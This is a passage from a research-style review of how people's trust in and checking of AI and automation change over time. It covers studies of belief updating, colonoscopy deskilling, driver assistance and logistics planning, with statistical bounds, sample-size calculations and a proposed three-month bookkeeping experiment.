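Trust ratings can also stay the same while people are learning. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 AI-assisted decisions about grammar, travel plans and images. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

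The researchers compared the changes with those that Bayes' rule would produce. On a scale where 1 means a full match and 0 means no response to the evidence, the average was 0.49 across all ratings and 0.95 among ratings that changed. People therefore seem to have updated either by about the right amount or not at all, though leaving out unchanged ratings is bound to make people look more responsive.

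An unchanged rating could mean that the person learned nothing, or that the change was too small to report. The second becomes more likely as experience grows. The standard used in the study is Laplace's rule adjusted for the person's opinion at the start, and it puts the chance that the AI will be right at:

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

- *p* is the person's opinion at the start.
- *S* is the number of past trials that this opinion is worth.
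- *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers seen since then.

If *p* is 70% and *S* is 10, a failure on the first trial lowers the estimate from 70% to 63.6%. After 100 correct answers, a failure lowers it only from 97.3% to 96.4%. Someone who rounds to the nearest five would answer 95 both before and after that failure. In a study lasting months, people could therefore update their estimates correctly and still give the same rating each time.

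Participants who gave the same rating throughout the experiment were on average about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, both at the start and at the end. Those who changed their rating at least once started about as far off but ended 21 points away. A 30-point error is too large to come from rounding to the nearest five or ten, so the participants who never changed their rating had either failed to learn or not bothered to report what they had learned.

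### Advice at work

Researchers have a harder time establishing whether people accept more wrong advice after months of use, because that requires knowing which advice was wrong. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI whose performance changed, in four sessions over two weeks. Across the dissertation's studies, Kahr concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time. Some early experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance had changed.

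Over years, the system is likely to change. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust it despite knowing its flaws, but inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust because they made it harder for the experts to understand and control. An expert with five years of use may have had only a few weeks with the current version, and experience with older versions is only partial evidence about the new one.

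The experts also overrode advice they knew to be correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. A laboratory experiment would count this as relying on the AI too little, but it may be good judgement at work if the system's criteria for a correct plan leave out how tiring the plan is for a driver. The interviews cannot show how often the experts accepted bad plans, because people can only describe the mistakes they noticed.

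Surveying a group repeatedly is easier than testing its decisions, but the results are harder to interpret. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Ratings of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8, while ratings of its data safety fell from 5.9 to 4.9. A single overall trust score could have hidden both changes in ratings.

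The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Some people left after one survey and others joined later, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The results therefore describe the groups who answered and cannot show how any individual changed. One of the main findings is that the share who approached hard problems by thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT rose from 14.3% to 39.1%, or from three people to nine. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.09 for that difference, though the researchers ran no significance tests themselves. They had no control group and describe the study as exploratory.

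Respondents also solved four mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. They could use ChatGPT, so these scores mix their own skill with the AI's. The study had no test without ChatGPT, so a better version of ChatGPT could hide a decline in unaided skill.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Lost skill is easier to look for in experienced doctors, because they were good at the task before the AI arrived. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. One aim of a colonoscopy is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that helps detect adenomas, but the doctors still did some examinations without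 it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI's introduction with those from the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the figures for the 19 doctors:

| Period | Unassisted examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
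| After the AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), equivalent to about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined.

The figures are consistent with one another, and the standard formula for comparing two percentages reproduces the interval. That formula treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, but each doctor performed about 76 of them on average. If the rate fell sharply for some doctors and not for others, the real uncertainty is greater. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw the decrease in several centres and among most of the doctors, so it is less likely that one or two people account for it.

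A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions longer-term trends, the season and the mix of patients as examples. A younger group of patients could lower the detection rate by itself, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

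Age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73 for examinations after the AI's introduction compared with those before. In a model that also included age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69, a slightly larger fall. Other differences between patients, such as the reason for the examination, could still have contributed.

Detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period would probably have a lower one in the next. The same could have happened among Carney and colleagues' car owners. Chance would not explain the fall across all four centres, but it makes the comparison between them unreliable.

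Doctors at similar centres without AI would have provided a better comparison. If their detection rate had also fallen over the same six months, the season or some other shared change would be the likely cause. Introducing the AI at different centres in different months, in random order, would have served the same purpose.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged another 34 without AI during the three months after its introduction. It seems unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like in that time. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI pointing things out. The researchers described the result to The Hospitalist as a change in behaviour.

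The timing of the fall could help to distinguish these explanations. The second period began when the AI arrived, so the doctors' experience with it ranged from none to three months. A fall in the first week would be too early for lost skill, while a gradual one would fit either fading skill or a growing habit. Researchers could then ask the doctors to mark every adenoma in recordings of old examinations. Doctors who found as many as before would still be able to recognise adenomas, and might need only a reminder to search as thoroughly as they used to.

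## What the length of a study allows it to conclude

Exposure in these studies ranged from five correct diagnoses to months of daily use. Simple arithmetic shows how much a person can reasonably conclude from an unbroken run of correct events, if the events are independent and the system does not change.

### What a run of correct events can establish

If a system fails on each event with probability *p*, the chance that it handles *n* events in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a run becomes. Setting its chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

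upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 correct events in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, because 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861. Any higher failure rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. When the number of correct events, *n*, is large, the bound is close to 3/*n* (the rule of three). Laplace's rule gives a best guess instead of a bound, and estimates the chance that the next event will be correct as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

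| Correct events, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Rule of three | Chance that the next event is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 95.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 99.99% |

After 20 correct events, a participant cannot rule out that the system fails one time in eight, while an operator who has seen 10,000 correct events can rule out any failure rate above about one in 3,300.

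These beliefs justify different amounts of checking. Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and always reveals a failure, and an undetected failure takes an hour to repair. By Laplace's rule, each check saves the participant an average of 164 seconds of repair work, but saves the operator only 0.4 seconds. The participant should check every time, while the operator would lose time by checking unless a failure took more than about 14 hours to repair. An operator who checks less than a participant may therefore be acting sensibly. Whether this is complacency depends on how much harm a failure would do.

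Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that, unlike the rule of three, works for confidence levels other than 95%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula above gives a 99% bound of 20.6% after 20 correct events.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The question about thoroughness applies to operators too, because they can count only the failures they notice. If they notice one failure in three, as Foroughi's participants did with the missed target, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 apparently correct events is 0.09% instead of 0.03%. A long run of apparent successes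 is no evidence of reliability if the operator never checks and the system's failures have no visible consequences.

Recruiting more participants does not make up for short exposure. If 100 people each see 20 correct events, the experimenter has seen 2,000, but each participant still has only 20 to learn from. Their behaviour shows how people act on the evidence of 20 events, however many participants there are.

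### One first failure per person

The number of participants does determine how precisely researchers can measure responses to a first failure, because each person supplies one yes-or-no result. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true error rates in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

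In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 27.3% of one group and 13.6% of the other accepted their first wrong diagnosis. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size takes about 135 people per group. The experiment had 22 per group, which gives only about a 20% chance of detecting it. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 20% versus 15%, would take about 900 people per group.

A study can also observe zero errors when the true error rate is well above zero. In another of Manzey's groups, none of the 22 people made an error, but the formula for correct events, applied to people, puts the 95% upper bound on that group's true error rate at 12.7%.

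Researchers studying how people react to a first automation failure need a new participant for each observation, because people react differently to later failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research on robots in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure and less after later ones.

Measuring how often people check takes fewer participants, because every event provides data. If the groups' average checking rates differ by half a standard deviation, 63 people per group are enough for 80% power. But some of Manzey's participants opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Researchers therefore need to record checking throughout and also include a failure at the end.

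### Five designs and their main threats

Researchers have several ways to study the effects of exposure, and each is vulnerable to a different problem:

| Design | What it can identify | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Random length of exposure before one failure | Whether longer exposure changes how people handle a first failure | Fatigue |
| Repeated sessions | How each person's trust and checking change | Learning that failures are coming |
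| Field trial split into periods | How behaviour changes in everyday use | Dropout |
| New users compared with experienced users | How the two groups differ at one point in time | Self-selection |
| Usage logs | How many people's behaviour changes over months | System updates |

Randomly assigning the length of exposure makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences. If people with longer exposure miss more failures, something about the longer exposure is probably responsible, but in a single session it may just have tired them. Researchers can largely remove the effect of tiredness by spreading the longer exposure over several days and timing the failure for the same minute of a session in both groups. Someone in their fourth half-hour session would then have worked no longer that day than someone in their first.

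When the same people return for several sessions, researchers can see whether some check the automation more over time while others check it less, which a comparison of group averages would hide. But once the automation has failed, participants have reason to expect it to fail again. Even without a failure, they may suspect that something will happen, as the Munich drivers perhaps did on their last day. Researchers can reduce these expectations by giving each person only one failure, in a randomly chosen session, and by not announcing which session will be the last.

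People may trust a system more over repeated sessions without thinking it has become more accurate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment in which people's reported trust in a robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. They may have learned which errors to expect, or become more comfortable with the robot.

Field trials can reveal behaviour that an experimenter would not have thought to test. For example, Mueller and colleagues observed that Tesla drivers made a habit of fitting other activities around the attention reminders. Researchers can also split a trial into periods, as Reagan and colleagues did with the Volvo drivers, and compare each person's behaviour across them. But people may leave the trial or stop using the system before the last period.

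Dropout can leave a wide range of possible results. In a hypothetical trial that starts with 150 drivers, 105 still use the system at the end, and 42 of those (40%) are often distracted. Had everyone stayed, the share could have been anywhere from 28%, if none of the 45 who left became often distracted, to 58%, if all of them did. Researchers can narrow this range by finding out why people left and how they were behaving shortly before.

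Self-selection is the main problem in comparing new and experienced users, including the owners and borrowers in the Virginia Tech study and Claude Code users with different numbers of sessions. An employer could avoid it by giving a new system to a randomly chosen half of the staff in January and to the other half in April. Testing both halves in April would compare three months of experience with none, on the same version of the system. Colleagues might still warn each other about its faults, so it would be better to choose people who do not work together.

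Usage logs can cover thousands of people for months, but the system may change in that time. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 2% of its actions and a user checks 20% of them. After an update, the agent makes mistakes in 1% of its actions, and the user checks 10%. If checking catches every mistake, the number that get through falls from 16 per thousand actions to 9, even though the user checks half as often. Judged by the checking rate alone, the user would seem to have become careless. To separate the effects of experience from the effects of updates, researchers can compare people who started at different times but are using the same version.

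### How rare repeated sessions are

Most research on automated driving cannot show change over time, because participants attend only one session. Frison, Forster and colleagues (2020) reviewed 161 papers published between 2010 and 2018 in *Where We Come from and Where We Are Going* and found that 152 of them (94.4%) reported single-session studies. In the other nine, people took part more than once. The review classifies five of these as short-term and three as long-term, which leaves one unaccounted for.

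Frison and colleagues point out that one of the papers in their long-term category surveyed Tesla drivers instead of measuring the same people repeatedly. They searched only three journals and three conferences, and left out systems that control speed but not steering, so their count excludes Beggiato's study of adaptive cruise control. A wider search would find more repeated-session studies, but would be unlikely to change the overall pattern.

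Frison and colleagues recommend longitudinal studies, especially for trust and acceptance, which may take time to settle. They think a single session can give reliable estimates of usability. The distinction is sensible because one session can be enough to show that people cannot find the button that turns off the automation.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as long-term. Mbelekani and Bengler (2023), in *Systemizing Long-Term Research*, describe a scheme that divides drivers' adaptation into five phases:

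- First encounter, lasting 1 to 6 hours
- Learning, lasting 3 to 4 weeks
- Trust, from 1 to 6 months
- Adjustment, from 6 to 12 months
- Readjustment, from 1 to 2 years

Mbelekani and Bengler cite other researchers who reserve "long-term" for studies of more than six months. They also report the criticism that these durations partly reflect how long people had a car with the system, not how much they used it. In the Volvo trials, for example, drivers in groups A and B would have finished the learning phase by calendar time after four weeks. But the analysed video contained less than 20 minutes of automation per driver, so by hours of use in that video, they had barely begun the first encounter.

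Short studies may also measure people's interest in a new technology instead of their lasting behaviour. Mbelekani and Bengler cite research suggesting that this novelty effect becomes small after about two months, and advise researchers to consider it in any study of up to three months. However, the two-month figure comes from research on learning with new technology, where novelty can temporarily improve performance. There is little reason to expect checking to follow the same timetable, since drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control levelled off after five drives.

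The direction of change is also hard to predict. Larsson and Varhelyi (2012), in *Long-term effects of advanced driver assistance systems*, found some indications that these systems have larger effects at the start of a study and smaller, stable effects later. But in two of the Volvo groups, distraction increased during the month. A short trial may therefore overstate some effects and understate others, so researchers cannot correct for its length with a single adjustment.

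### Does duration matter by itself?

In three experiments published in 2022, researchers tested how people's choice of automation changes with experience. Participants repeatedly chose between four modes, ranging from manual control to supervising the automation. In the first experiment, they had no previous exposure and chose for only a short time. In the second, they briefly tried every mode beforehand, and in the third, they had more extensive experience of one mode. The second and third experiments covered both short and longer periods of use.

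Both earlier exposure and length of use influenced which modes people chose and how they rated them. The researchers concluded that short studies may not be suitable for studying how people and machines work together. Their conclusion is convincing for choices between modes. If people choose differently after trying the alternatives, an experiment with complete beginners measures a preference that may not last.

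The evidence on earlier exposure is weaker than the evidence on length of use, because the type of exposure varied between experiments that may also have differed in other ways. Longer use also brings practice and boredom, so an effect of length does not show that people's expectations of the automation had changed. Someone who chooses a more automated mode may still check it carefully, so we can infer little from these results about whether people would miss a failure.

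The researchers also found that people did not choose modes mainly according to their ratings of trust, acceptance, workload or performance. Lee's model predicted people's use of automation in the pasteurisation plant well, but it included self-confidence and other factors as well as trust, so trust may have contributed much less than the model's accuracy suggests. Researchers who want to know what people will use after three months should record what people use, since trust ratings may not predict it.

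*Long-term is no term* (Nkusi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on drivers and automated vehicles, makes a stronger claim. According to the Technical University of Munich, it concluded that drivers' adaptation through repeated exposure seems to depend more on the sequence and quality of key events than on the length of exposure. The university says the review also examined how researchers use the term "long-term", sometimes misleadingly.

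Several experiments suggest that what people experience with automation may matter more than how long they use it. An early failure in Manzey's experiment and alternating reliability in Singh's both made a clearer difference than extra exposure did, and drivers in the Munich study reacted faster if they had experienced announced limits.

But these experiments varied exposure too little to test the effect of duration fairly. Exposure differed by only 15 correct diagnoses in Manzey's experiment and half an hour in Singh's, and it did not vary in the Munich experiment. The experiments show that events matter, but to compare the effects of events and duration, researchers would also have to vary exposure by weeks or months.

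Longer use also makes people more likely to encounter a rare failure. Even when nothing goes wrong, time can have an effect, as when Beggiato's drivers forgot the limits they had not encountered on the road. The review's conclusion is therefore best read as a warning against describing exposure only in hours or weeks. A study should also report how many correct events, announced limits and failures each person experienced.

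### A three-month study of first failures

A study could vary the number of correct events and the time since first use separately, and test every participant with a single failure. For example, software could propose a matching purchase order for each invoice, and a bookkeeper could open the order to check it before approving payment. This task is convenient because a person can handle many invoices in an hour, the computer can record every check, and the researchers can block the wrong payment.

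The researchers would recruit freelance bookkeepers who work from home, do not know each other and have never used such software. Each would process 40 invoices in an hour every working day for 12 weeks. The researchers would tell everyone that the software is accurate but not perfect, and obtain consent for unannounced tests. They would then assign people at random to three groups:

| Group | Weeks 1–11 | Week 12 | Correct matches seen before the failure | Time since first use |
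|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Software every day | Software every day | 2,340 | 11 weeks |
| Occasional | Software on one day in weeks 1, 5 and 9, otherwise by hand | By hand until Thursday, then software | 140 | 11 weeks |
| New | By hand | Software from Monday | 140 | 3 days |

On Thursday of the last week, the software would make its only mistake on the 21st invoice, matching a bill for 60 chairs to an order for 50. Everyone would have been working for about half an hour that day, so fatigue should be similar, and everyone would be using the same version of the software. Nobody would know that the study was about to end.

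By Laplace's rule, people in the daily group should estimate the chance of a mistake on the next invoice at 0.04%, and people in the other groups at 0.7%. Comparing the daily and occasional groups would show the effect of seeing more correct matches over the same 11 weeks. Comparing the occasional and new groups would show the effect of spreading the same 140 matches over a longer time.

Before the study, 60 other bookkeepers would process the invoice for the chairs by hand. If all 60 noticed the discrepancy, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate by hand would be 4.9%. The difficulty of the invoice could then hardly explain a much higher miss rate with the software.

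The main measure would be whether people approved the wrong match. The researchers would also collect:

- whether people opened each purchase order, and for how long
- a trust rating at the end of every day with the software, so that a rating in week 12 would not seem unusual
- what quantity people remembered seeing on the order for the chairs, asked straight after their decision
- how many planted errors they found by hand the next day

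The manual test is necessary because the daily group would have had less practice at matching invoices themselves. If they missed more planted errors than the others, lost skill might explain why they approved the wrong match. If they found just as many, they probably missed the software's mistake because they had stopped looking for one.

If 25% of one group would approve the wrong match, the researchers might want enough people to detect a rise to 40%. With two main comparisons, they could halve the significance level to 2.5% for each, which raises the factor in the formula from 7.85 to 9.5. They would then need 9.5 × (0.1875 + 0.24) / 0.15², or 181 people per group. To allow for 20% dropout, they would have to start with 227 per group, or 681 in total. They should report dropout separately for each group, because more people might quit after weeks of matching invoices by hand than after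 using the software for as long.

At €20 an hour, wages would come to as much as €817,000, compared with the €3,920 that Manzey and colleagues paid participants in their first experiment. A company that needed the invoices processed anyway could cover much of that cost, so a good time for such a study would be when a company already plans to introduce new software.

If about 25% of each of the three groups approved the wrong match, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between any two groups would be roughly ±9 percentage points. That result would rule out a large effect of exposure over three months, but not a moderate one. It would also provide little evidence about an operator who has seen 10,000 correct events, which would take 250 working days at 40 invoices a day.
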